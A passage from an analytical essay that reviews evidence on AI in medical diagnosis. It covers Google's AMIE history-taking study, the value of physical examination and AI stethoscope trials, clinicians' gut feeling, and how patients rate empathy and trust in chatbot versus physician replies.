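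The conversation had five phases. AMIE first asked for basic details and the main complaint. It then took the history, choosing each question based on the conditions under consideration and the information still missing. Next, it asked questions to distinguish between the remaining possibilities and gave the patient a summary to correct. It then presented possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. Finally, it answered the patient's questions, sometimes revising its assessment, until the patient ended the chat.

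A physician watched every chat live on a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the chat if someone seemed in danger of harm, if it was distressing the patient, if it could lead to clinical harm or if the patient asked. Supervisors stopped none of the 100 completed conversations, but they made remarks to three patients. In one case, the supervisor checked for an emergency that the patient turned out not to have. In another, the supervisor explained when to seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which summarises the *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

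A hundred conversations are too few to show that serious problems are rare. If 3% of conversations had a problem that required stopping the conversation, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate could be close to 3%. Clinic staff had also excluded anyone who needed emergency care, so Mrs Dale could not have taken part.

Of the 100 patients, 98 then saw a clinician as planned. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's answers worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the notes, test results and specialists' letters. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 (75%) and in its top seven for 88 (90%).

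Graders also compared AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses with the clinicians' lists, without being told which was which, and found no significant difference in quality. They rated the clinicians' management plans as more practical and cost-effective. The blinding was imperfect, since about 70% of the graders' guesses about the source were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. They guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases.

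This comparison doesn't show who took the better history. The clinicians could examine the patient, read the record and, in most cases, read AMIE's conversation, while AMIE had only the chat. But AMIE usually produced longer lists, and the researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one, which hid any advantage from considering more possibilities. With 98 patients, the study could also have missed a modest difference in either direction.

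Brodeur and colleagues also tracked how AMIE's list of possible diagnoses changed during each conversation. In the conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, the list was already much more accurate after the first exchange, and it improved further as AMIE asked more questions. In the others, more questions didn't help, though this is partly true by definition because those conversations ended without the right diagnosis. AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, so it couldn't be used to tell when AMIE had missed something. Doctors have the same problem, according to research that Brodeur and colleagues cite.

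Clinicians who read the conversation beforehand found it helped them prepare for 33 of 44 visits. In interviews, they compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more checking it. Some supervisors rated AMIE higher, at the level of a doctor in specialist training, but warned that clinicians might settle on its suggestions too early. The delayed clot tests in the veterans' hospitals are a reason to take that warning seriously.

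### Who took part, and who decided the right answer

The clinicians received AMIE's conversation, including its list of diagnoses, before the visit. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical opinion. AMIE may therefore have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers used to score it. Clinicians reported that the conversation had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57% of the 44 visits for which they had read it. If AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong for five of the 52 patients without a confirming test, and the clinician adopted it each time, its corrected score for the first diagnosis would be 50 out of 98, or 51%.

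The effect is probably not much larger than that. In the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test confirmed, AMIE's accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower. In at least 16 visits, the clinician hadn't had a chance to read the conversation beforehand. Sending clinicians the transcript for a randomly chosen half of the patients would have solved the problem and shown whether AMIE helped them make better diagnoses.

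The study had no comparison group of similar visits without AMIE, so it can't show that AMIE improved anything about the visit. Clinicians did say in interviews that they built rapport faster and that patients arrived better prepared. Google announced the study under a more hopeful title, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). Google's parent company funded the study.

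The patients were also easier to interview than the average visitor to the clinic. They were volunteers, and 140 initially agreed to take part during a period with 1,452 urgent visits. Over half of those visits were by people over 60, whereas most participants who gave their age were under 50. The study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, didn't speak English as their main language or didn't have a laptop or desktop computer. Supervisors said older patients often needed much longer, because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

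The study's rules excluded two patients because of what came up in their chats with AMIE. The reason for the visit in their notes was not what they really wanted to discuss, which was related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. AMIE seems to have found the real complaint in both cases, but the results leave them out.

### Patients who forget, guess, minimise or lie

Hardly any of this research tests whether a program can recognize an unreliable account. AMIE gives patients a summary to correct, which guards against its own misunderstandings and may remind some patients of things they forgot. The summary doesn't catch false beliefs, because a patient who is wrong about the date of an operation will confirm the wrong date.

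Physicians who graded the Boston conversations judged AMIE's questions about medicines inadequate for only one patient. But graders reading a transcript can notice only when a question is missing, and can't tell whether a patient's answer is true. If Mrs Dale had typed that she was taking her tablets when she wasn't, the graders would have seen a sensible question and a clear answer.

Patients may give a worse history to a machine than to a physician. Nagda and colleagues cite a study by Reis and colleagues in which people reported their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot rather than a physician. In the Boston study, fewer than half the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, which is another reason to withhold information.

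Patients may be more open with a machine about embarrassing subjects, though. Brodeur and colleagues mention research in which some patients trusted a chatbot more because it didn't judge them, and another study in which patients particularly liked using one for sensitive matters. The Cornell Medical Index, a questionnaire from 1949, also brought out relevant facts that physicians had missed when taking the history. Patients might therefore tell a machine less about a cough and more about drinking, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

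Current systems don't make full use of the additional clues in a voice or face. Nagda and colleagues describe research in which voice programs could identify distress or sarcasm when asked, yet often ignored these cues when making a decision. Their own tests of AMIE included only a few difficult patients, and they suggest adding more whose words contradict what the camera shows.

A proper test would give actors a false story and the truth behind it. An actor might claim to be taking the tablets, and admit the truth only if the interviewer asked about side effects or questioned an inconsistency. Researchers could count how often doctors and programs reached the truth, and how often they wrongly doubted actors who told the truth from the start. With real patients, they could check statements about medicines against pharmacy records or blood levels. Either design would test the judgement that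 the doctor on LessWrong thought machines would lack.

### The 2014 forecast about history taking

That doctor expected machines to remain unable to take a history for "quite some time". AMIE took histories from patient actors by January 2024 and from real patients in 2025, so the prediction held for about ten years at most. AI can now take a history from a willing adult who can type and has one complaint that isn't an emergency.

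The predicted order has done worse. If conversation came last, programs should have mastered patients' records well before they could interview anyone. But in 2024, AMIE diagnosed more accurately than physicians in typed consultations, while Hager and colleagues found other models well behind doctors on raw hospital records. These results fit the order based on Moravec's argument, in which machines learn to talk early, better than the order by kind of task. They don't prove that conversation came first, because the models differed and an actor with a tidy script is easier to deal with than a messy chart.

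The commenter who disagreed with the doctor was right that a program could take a history. But no study here has properly tested the doctor's claim about judging reliability, so it is still unclear whether a program is worse than a doctor at judging if a patient's story is consistent.

No one has tested the advantage of having known a patient for years. Each Boston patient used AMIE once, without it having access to earlier records, and some patients saw a clinician who wasn't their usual doctor. Google has tested AMIE over several visits with actors, but an actor has no real past for a family doctor to remember. A fair test would compare a patient's own doctor with a program that had the full record and every earlier conversation, to see which first detected that the patient's account didn't sound like her.

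## Examining the body and noticing how ill someone looks

AMIE questioned its Boston patients by text, and the clinicians who saw them afterwards did the physical examination. In an examination, doctors notice signs, such as a murmur or a rash, and perform manoeuvres, such as pressing on an abdomen or tapping a knee, to bring out hidden signs. They also form a clinical gestalt, an overall impression of how ill the patient is.

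A machine may lack the sensors, hands or training examples to examine a patient or judge how ill they look. Sensors are a fairly small obstacle, since a camera and a microphone can record most of what doctors see and hear. They can't record smells, though, and *The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine* (Verghese and McGee, 2025) lists several that help with diagnosis, including the fruity breath of a dangerous diabetic crisis. Examination manoeuvres require hands. Judging how ill someone looks may require only a camera and a microphone, but developers have few recorded examples to train a program on.

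### What a sign is worth

Doctors can express the value of a sign as a likelihood ratio, the share of people with the disease who have the sign divided by the share of people without the disease who have it. This ratio is the fraction in the odds form of Bayes' rule. Finding a sign with a ratio below 1 makes the disease less likely.

For patients with chest pain and breathlessness, Verghese and McGee give ratios for signs of high pressure in the left side of the heart, which suggests heart failure. Crackling sounds in the lungs, which doctors routinely listen for, have no significant value here. The abdominojugular test, in which the examiner presses on the patient's belly and watches whether the neck veins swell and stay swollen, is much better. The ratio is 8 if they do and 0.3 if they don't. If Mrs Dale's doctor had put the chance of worsening heart failure at 30%, a positive test would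 have raised it to 77% and a negative one would have lowered it to 11%. The negative result would have made a clot a more likely explanation before any blood test.

Examiners often disagree about physical signs, but specialists also disagree about images, so disagreement is a poor reason to trust the examination less than a scan. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two examiners agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For judging whether the neck veins are swollen, studies have found kappas from 0.08 to 0.71, but for the abdominojugular test kappa is 0.92. For recognising a patch of possible pneumonia on a chest X-ray, it is only 0.38 to 0.58.

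Some valve disease makes little noise, which limits what physicians can detect by listening for murmurs. Many also miss a narrowed mitral valve by ear, which suggests that they listen badly. In *Heart murmurs in the general population*, Davidsen, Andersen and colleagues (2025) recorded the heart sounds of 2,082 Norwegian adults aged 40 or over who also had an echocardiogram. Two family doctors judged most of the recordings, became very practised at it, and could consult a picture of the sound when in doubt. A murmur was audible in all 45 people with a narrowed aortic valve, but in only 43% of those with a significantly leaking aortic valve and 29% of those with a leaking mitral valve. Of the 392 people with significant valve disease, 139 had an audible murmur.

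A doctor in the room could have moved the stethoscope or asked the patient to turn over, so these figures may slightly understate what listening can achieve. But even cardiologists who judge recorded heart sounds miss about as much valve disease as family doctors do, according to *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*.

Hearing a murmur doesn't reliably indicate valve disease either. In the Norwegian study, about seven in ten of the 487 people with a murmur had no significant valve disease. Among people with a murmur, the chance of valve disease was 10% for a woman under 70 who had never had a heart attack and 67% for a man of 70 or over who had had one.

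### Examinations that nobody performs

Verghese, Charlton and colleagues collected 208 physician accounts of errors due to an inadequate examination (*Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors*, 2015). In 63% of them, nobody performed the relevant examination. In 14%, the examiner found the sign but misinterpreted it, and in 11% the examiner missed the sign or didn't look for it. The error delayed or prevented the diagnosis in 76% of cases, and in 17% the patient received unnecessary radiation or contrast dye.

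Physicians chose which stories to tell in this survey, which was sent to 5,000 of them, according to Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam*. The stories can't show how common such errors are, and dramatic ones are probably over-represented. Still, better hearing or eyesight would not have prevented most of the errors. Verghese and McGee describe a patient with chest pain whose doctors had already injected dye into the heart's arteries when somebody noticed the blistering rash of shingles on the left side of the chest.

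Students also leave out much of the physical examination. *FAMULATUR PLUS* cites research in which medical students used only about 60% of the techniques their teachers expected in a general examination. In its own study, 24 students typically carried out one of six required head and neck examinations before a 30-day course and five afterwards. They knew an examiner would assess a recording of them, so they might have done fewer on a busy ward.

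If doctors often skip the examination, a machine can be useful without matching a careful cardiologist, as long as it is better than no examination and someone uses it.

### AI stethoscopes in the clinic

An AI stethoscope records heart sounds through a microphone. Software removes background noise, divides the recording into heartbeats, measures features of each one and classifies the result. In a study publicised by the European Society of Cardiology (2026), 357 American patients aged 50 or over were examined with both an ordinary stethoscope and an AI one. The AI stethoscope detected 92.3% of the moderate to severe valve disease, compared with 46.2% for the ordinary one, but its specificity was lower (86.9% compared with 95.6%).

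The sensitivity figures come from just 13 patients with audible valve disease, as Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*. The AI device found 12 of them and the doctors found six. Among 1,000 similar patients, the AI device would find about 17 more cases than the doctors and raise about 84 more false alarms. The extra cases may justify the extra false alarms, because the next step is a harmless ultrasound scan. Several of the researchers were current or former employees of the manufacturer, so an independent test would be useful.

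The largest test in ordinary practice was TRICORDER, a British trial that randomly assigned 96 general practices, with about 702,000 patients, to receive AI stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue as usual. The software looked for heart failure, valve disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let clinicians decide when to use the stethoscopes.

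After a year, the practices with the device had diagnosed heart failure at a 6% lower rate than the others, though the data were compatible with anything from 14% fewer diagnoses to 2% more. Detection of the other two conditions didn't improve significantly either. By then, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or rarely used it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Mihir Kelshiker, one of the lead researchers, blamed the extra steps the device added to an appointment and its poor connection to the practices' record systems.

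The trial became known for a much more favourable result. Patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely as similar patients in the other practices to be diagnosed with heart failure, 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. Medcalf takes this to mean that the device performed well but doctors used it too little, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, a statement from Imperial College London, where the trial's leaders work.

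Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician, is more cautious in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The researchers chose practices at random, but doctors chose which patients to examine with the new stethoscope. They presumably use it when they already suspect heart trouble. The researchers matched the examined patients with similar ones elsewhere, but they had enough data to include only about half of those examined, and medical records don't fully capture a doctor's suspicion.

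Some arithmetic supports Lumley's caution. Let x be the share of new heart failure diagnoses that the examined patients would have accounted for anyway, and R the factor by which the device raises detection in them. If the device changes nothing for other patients, then

rate with the device / rate without it = 1 + x × (R − 1)

If R is 2.33 and the whole expression is at most 1.02, x can be at most 1.5%. But doctors examined 12,725 patients, 1.8% of those registered, and chose people with breathlessness, tiredness or swollen legs, who surely account for far more than 1.5% of new heart failure. The true benefit was therefore probably much smaller than 2.33, unless chance differences between the practices hid a benefit that large. If R is 1.28, the lowest value compatible with the matched comparison, x could be as high as 7%, which is more plausible.

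A blood test or scan showed that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. The researchers advise using it only for patients with symptoms, so someone must first identify those patients.

AI examination may be more useful where the alternatives are poor. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* describes a randomised trial in Nigeria in which an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of a heart muscle disease that occurs around pregnancy, compared with routine care. Few clinics there could offer an echocardiogram.

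### Replacing the sign with a picture

Another approach is to look at the heart valves with ultrasound instead of listening to them. *Rheumatic Heart Disease Screening Based on Phonocardiogram* describes a study by Godown and colleagues that compared the two methods in 1,317 people in Uganda. About 45 of them had definite rheumatic heart disease, which damages the valves after an infection. Experienced cardiologists using a stethoscope detected 22% of these cases, or about ten people. Cheap handheld ultrasound detected 98%, or about 44 people, with slightly more false alarms.

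But the cardiologists also read the ultrasound images, and communities can't screen everyone this way partly because such experts are scarce. One AI program tells the person holding the probe how to tilt or slide it until the picture is good enough, and another interprets the picture. Nurses with no previous ultrasound training have obtained usable heart images with this kind of guidance. *Diagnostic Accuracy of AI-Assisted Focused Cardiac Ultrasound (FOCUS) in Primary Care* argues for using such tools in family practices, where doctors often overlook the early signs of heart disease.

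Cameras can replace some other observations. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, so software can estimate a pulse from video. Judging behaviour is harder, and AMIE usually failed to recognise tremor in short clips. The model may have been trained on too few labelled examples, or the clips may have had too few frames per second. A missing sensor is an unlikely explanation, because a tremor is plainly visible on good video.

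Verghese and McGee give Parkinson's disease as an example of a condition that no scan or blood test diagnoses. Doctors recognise it by tremor, slowness and stiffness, so the examination is the reference standard. A program that watches people walk could learn to agree with neurologists, but to show that it is better than they are, researchers would have to wait and see how each patient's illness developed.

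### Hands

A doctor feels stiffness, unlike tremor, by moving the patient's arm. A camera can't directly detect stiffness or a tender abdomen. To check for tenderness, a surgeon presses gently at first, feels whether the muscles tighten, watches the patient's face and decides where to press next. The Leeds program depended on registrars for all of these findings.

Physical examination is the part of diagnosis that best fits Moravec's paradox. Engineers have built robot arms that hold an ultrasound probe against the body and control how hard it presses. Examining an abdomen is harder, because the robot must adjust its pressure to the patient's reaction, and a mistake can hurt someone who is already in pain. Robotic examination is still largely experimental in 2026, and a person held the instrument in the stethoscope and ultrasound studies above.

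Training data are missing here too, because hospitals have no archive of how firmly surgeons pressed and what they felt. A glove with pressure sensors could collect such data during ordinary examinations. A program trained on them might interpret what a nurse's hand feels, long before a robot could do the pressing.

Patients can also perform parts of the examination themselves, as the actors did when AMIE told them which movements to make. This works for raising an arm or pressing on a sore spot but less well for testing reflexes, and patients who are confused or very ill can't do it at all.

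### A doctor's feeling that something is wrong

Gestalt is the hardest ability to define and, for serious illness in children, possibly the most valuable. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) studied 3,890 children whom Belgian family doctors and community paediatricians saw for a sudden illness. Before any test results came back, each child's doctor recorded whether the history and examination pointed to a serious illness (the clinical impression) and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why.

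Only 21 of the children went into hospital with a serious infection, such as pneumonia or meningitis. Doctors had judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, and six of these were among the 21. The doctors had had a gut feeling about two of the six, and about 44 of the 3,363 who had no serious infection. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(2 / 6) / (44 / 3,363) = 25.5

That is three times the ratio for a positive abdominojugular test. A doctor's gut feeling raised a child's chance of serious infection from about 0.2% to about 4%, which is high enough to justify a second opinion. But the result depends on two children. If the doctor had not had a gut feeling about one of them, the ratio would have been about 13, and the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from 7.9 to 82.

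Doctors were more likely to have the feeling if the child was drowsy, didn't laugh, breathed abnormally, or had lost weight or had a convulsion. Apart from a convulsion, the strongest influence was the parents' worry that this illness was different from earlier ones, which a program could ask them about. These factors explained only about a third of the variation, so either doctors were also responding to something else or their feelings were partly arbitrary.

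In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) studied 8,394 English children with a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians who had a gut feeling were more likely to prescribe antibiotics or refer the child to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other findings linked to admission, gut feeling didn't predict which children would be admitted within 30 days.

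Van den Bruel and colleagues tested whether the feeling added anything to a doctor's overall verdict, while Turnbull and colleagues compared it with a long list of recorded symptoms and signs to see whether it added anything to those. Both results could be right if the feeling reflects signs that doctors notice but give too little weight. In that case, a program given the full list might not need the feeling. The English clinicians also reported it for 20% of children and the Belgian ones for only 3%, so they may not have meant the same thing by it. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a hospital study, again found the feeling to be of limited value, especially in junior doctors, although a sense of reassurance did predict that a child had no serious bacterial infection.

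In adults, the value of gestalt depends on the disease. For lung clots, *Accuracy of physicians’ intuitive risk estimation* (van Maanen, Martens and colleagues, 2023) pooled data on 20,770 patients from 16 studies. Among patients whose doctors thought a clot the most likely diagnosis, 29% had one, compared with 9% of the rest. The sensitivity was 74% and the specificity 61%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. The judgement seemed less informative in patients with heart failure, like Mrs Dale. Those whose doctors thought a clot most likely were twice as likely to have one as the rest, compared with three times as likely among patients without heart failure.

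Other studies measured gestalt by AUROC:

| Condition and patients | Doctors' gestalt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lung clot, 598 patients in primary care | 0.77 | Wells score, 0.80 |
| Heart attack or threatened heart attack, 840 emergency patients | 0.64 | Coin toss, 0.5 |
| Sepsis, critically ill emergency patients | 0.90 | All screening scores lower |

The first row comes from *Ruling Out Pulmonary Embolism in Primary Care* (2016). The difference there could easily be due to chance, and results from emergency departments have been mixed. The Wells score was still more useful in practice because, combined with a D-dimer test, it ruled out a clot in 45% of patients, compared with 25% for gestalt, with almost the same small share of missed clots.

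The heart result, which *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* takes from research by Kline and colleagues, probably understates how well doctors judge by gestalt. Kline's team left out anyone with clear changes on the ECG and anyone the treating doctor thought needed admission. This removed many of the patients doctors could recognise by gestalt, and only 23 of those who remained had the disease.

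The sepsis result is the most impressive. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), Knack and colleagues asked emergency doctors to rate the likelihood of sepsis within 15 minutes of the patient's arrival. A summary from the University of Maryland School of Medicine reports that this rating beat every score at both 15 minutes and one hour. The Epic study left out patients who were septic this early. Before laboratory results arrive, a formula has few data to use, but a doctor can already see the patient's colour and breathing.

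A machine might still be able to learn the same impression from videos of each child's first minutes with the doctor, which would capture the drowsiness, the breathing and the parents' words. But to include 1,000 serious infections at the Belgian rate, developers would have to film about 185,000 children. They would need more than half a million to include 1,000 serious infections that doctors had initially judged not to be serious, the cases where help matters most. Developers could instead train a program on doctors' gut feelings, which are far more common than serious infections, but it would also learn the doctors' false alarms.

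Some diagnostic formulas include the clinician's gut feeling. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for ruling out serious infection in children that combines it with three other items: breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged one to two and a half. Like the Wells score, the rule requires someone to look at the patient first. It has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%.

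### Dividing the examination

A nurse, a relative or the patient can hold the sensor while software interprets the recording, so much of the examination may never need one machine that does everything. IDx-DR already works this way for diabetic eye disease, which Verghese and McGee still list among the conditions that doctors diagnose mainly by examination.

The American stethoscope study offers a little more support for dividing the work, because trained study coordinators, rather than family doctors, held the AI device. Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation considers this a weakness, Hinze reports, because it leaves open how well family doctors would use it. A nurse who recorded every breathless patient's heart before the appointment might also avoid the extra steps that put British doctors off.

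Clinicians who defend the traditional examination answer that someone must still know what to look for. In Verghese and McGee's account, the examiner uses the patient's history to identify possible diagnoses, then looks for the few signs that would distinguish them. AHRQ, an American agency that works on patient safety, gives the example of dizziness, where a doctor who knows the evidence checks for three specific abnormalities of eye movement. If the pattern suggests an inner-ear problem, the likelihood ratio for a stroke in the back of the brain is 0.02, which reduces a 10% chance of such a stroke to about 0.2%. But that figure applies to people with continuing vertigo, nausea and vomiting. If a nurse filmed the eyes of someone whose dizziness had passed, there would be no valid way to interpret the video, even if the recording was good.

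This answer is weaker than it was, because the person who knows what to look for no longer has to be in the room. Software like MAI-DxO could probably now prompt a nurse to film a patient's eyes, or to take off the patient's shirt and photograph the chest. It would help least with signs that the patient's complaint gives no reason to look for. Verghese and McGee describe a patient with painful wrists and ankles whose doctors ordered one test after another for immune diseases, until someone noticed swollen fingertips that pointed to lung cancer. A phone could have photographed the fingertips, but no one had thought they were relevant.

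If a hospital collected the same photographs and recordings from everyone, it would catch more of these signs but also raise many false alarms. Recording the heart of every adult over 40 in Norway would reveal a murmur in nearly a quarter of them, most without significant valve disease. A short list of checks might work better. Verghese and colleagues estimate that examining the skin, abdomen, groin and genitals more carefully could have halved the errors they collected, though a nurse would have to feel for some of those signs, such as a trapped hernia.

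When the work is divided, findings may also fail to reach the person or program that needs them. Verghese and McGee describe a patient with a paralysed eye nerve whose scan a radiologist had reported as normal. The clinicians told the radiologist that one pupil was dilated, which suggests that something is pressing on the nerve. The radiologist looked again and found a bulging artery in the brain. A program given only the scan would have lacked the information that prompted the second look.

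## Empathy, trust and decisions that depend on the patient's values

A doctor can find a swollen calf that the patient never mentioned, but she learns much of what she needs to know only if the patient decides to tell her. People who expect clinicians to keep an advantage here usually credit empathy, but they use the word to cover three different things. Empathy itself means showing patients that one understands how they feel. Trust means that patients tell the clinician what they would rather hide. Accountability means having to answer for the advice afterwards, to the patient, an employer or a court. Someone can have one of these without the others. A brusque surgeon may be fully accountable, for example, while a con artist can be warm and hear many secrets without answering to anyone.

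Mrs Dale might admit that she stopped taking her tablets, which could change her diagnosis. She might do so because the doctor seems kind, because she believes the conversation is confidential, or because she expects the doctor to do something about it.

### Ratings of written replies

Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and a program could do both without feeling anything. Some people argue that a program can't be empathic because it can't feel, but *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* argues that this is a stricter standard than medicine applies to its own staff.

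In the best-known study, Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum. Clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 such comparisons. Chatbots were rated significantly more empathetic in 13, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. Pooling 13 of the 15 studies put chatbots ahead by 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would be rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time.

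These studies compared written text, and most of the raters were clinicians, students or people standing in for the patient. Only one study used a validated empathy scale. In four, the questions came from Reddit, where the people replying were unpaid and answering strangers. Length also mattered in a study of plastic surgery questions, where ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than the clinicians' but its brief ones did not score significantly higher.

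Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a slightly larger difference of 1.02 standard deviations, but from only four studies. Their review shares at least two studies with Howcroft's, including the one by Ayers, so the two results are only partly independent. They found no study that measured trust over the long term.

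Rating a single reply also puts responders who need more information at a disadvantage. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* reports that physicians often began with a series of questions, while chatbots gave long lists of possible explanations and only occasionally asked for details. "Have you had surgery recently?" doesn't sound especially warm, but the answer might help a physician diagnose a blood clot.

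The chatbots' lead is smaller or disappears in some studies of serious illness. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated explanations about end-of-life treatment in intensive care. About 43% of the physicians' explanations and 42% of the AI's scored at least 4 for empathy, compared with 85% of the AI drafts that a physician had revised.

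In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients judged replies from a chatbot and from physicians to messages from people with cancer. When the message called only for information, the patients trusted the chatbot's replies about as much as the physicians'. When it called for a medical decision, they gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to 49% of the chatbot's replies and 7% of the physicians'. They also found the chatbot's replies on decisions less complete, so they may have had good reason to trust them less.

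In the Boston study of AMIE, real patients rated their own conversations with it. Brodeur and colleagues compared these ratings with those of physicians who had read the transcripts. On all four questions that both groups answered, including one about empathy, the patients rated AMIE lower than the physicians did. The patients' ratings also tended to be lower than those given by actors in earlier AMIE studies. Most of the patients' ratings were still favourable, and in interviews patients often called AMIE empathetic. But the patients didn't rate their clinicians on the same questions, so we can't tell from the study whether they found AMIE or their clinicians more empathetic.

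Text also leaves out much of what a clinician does to show empathy. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* cites research by Montague and colleagues in which eye contact influenced patients' perception of a doctor's empathy more than anything else. The ratings suggest that chatbots write more empathetic messages than busy physicians do. It is still unknown whether patients would also feel better understood by a chatbot than by a doctor sitting opposite them.

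### The same words under a different label

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the quality of the text from the reputation of its author. They took 65 of Ayers's questions with both answers and showed each of 1,454 Americans one question and one answer. They chose at random whether to say that a physician or a chatbot had written it, regardless of the truth. These are the average ratings out of five:

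| Real author | Stated author | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

ChatGPT's answers scored about 1.0 point higher for empathy than the physicians' answers, averaged over both labels. Labeling an answer as a physician's raised its empathy score by 0.3, averaged over both sources. For trust, the differences were about 0.8 and 0.4, so the label mattered more relative to the text than it did for empathy. Participants still trusted correctly labeled ChatGPT answers more than correctly labeled physician answers.

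The label effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who misremembered the stated author or failed other checks, which left 978 people in the physician-label groups and 476 in the chatbot-label groups. If the groups started out the same size, many more people were excluded after being told the author was a chatbot, perhaps because they didn't believe it.

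Much of ChatGPT's lead seems to come from the physicians' lack of time. Coders who didn't know who had written each answer rated how hurried it seemed, on a scale from one to three. The physicians averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11, the largest difference on any of the 13 features coded. Few physicians have twenty minutes for each message, but one who did might write quite differently.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same advice on topics such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy, and varied only the stated source. People rated advice from "AI" as less reliable and less empathetic than advice from a "human physician", and in the second of two experiments they were less willing to follow it. The differences were small (roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations), but they remained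 when people were told that a physician had worked with the AI. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

The prejudice extends to doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned that the physician used AI, even for administrative work. People's guesses about authorship show the same prejudice. Volunteers in *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* preferred the chatbots' answers when they didn't know the source, yet they tended to guess that a chatbot had written the answers they liked less.

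These findings show that people prefer a human source, not that physicians give better advice, since the advice in the Reis experiments was identical. That preference may deserve respect for its own sake, as a wish to see a female doctor does, and it can affect health if patients ignore good advice because of the label. But *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* notes that this research mostly measured what people said they would do. When Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly written the advice, 18.5% of those who saw the AI label saved it, compared with 19.3% of those who saw the physician label.

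The preference also depends on what the AI is doing. Patients in focus groups for *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* rated their comfort with an AI scribe at 4.24 out of five, but their comfort with a computer-generated person telling them about a new diagnosis at 1.68. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, telling patients that automated tools had helped with a message reduced their satisfaction only slightly.

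### What people tell a machine

Diagnosis depends more on whether patients tell the machine the truth than on whether they like it. The usual evidence that patients tell a machine more is an experiment by Lucas and colleagues, in which people had a clinical screening interview with a virtual human on a screen. According to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), participants who believed the interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things, worried less about the impression they made and showed more sadness than those who believed a person was involved. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) reports similar behaviour outside the laboratory. Users of an AI health diary wrote about things like a relative's death, and one said it felt comfortable because the system was "not an actual person".

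Other research, however, suggests that people are less willing to disclose symptoms to a chatbot than to a doctor in person. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot. The last two did not differ significantly, so communicating by text may have discouraged disclosure as much as the chatbot did. The comparison is also hard to interpret because people in the doctor-by-text group tended to agree that they had been chatting with a machine (5.12 out of seven, against 5.92 in the chatbot group).

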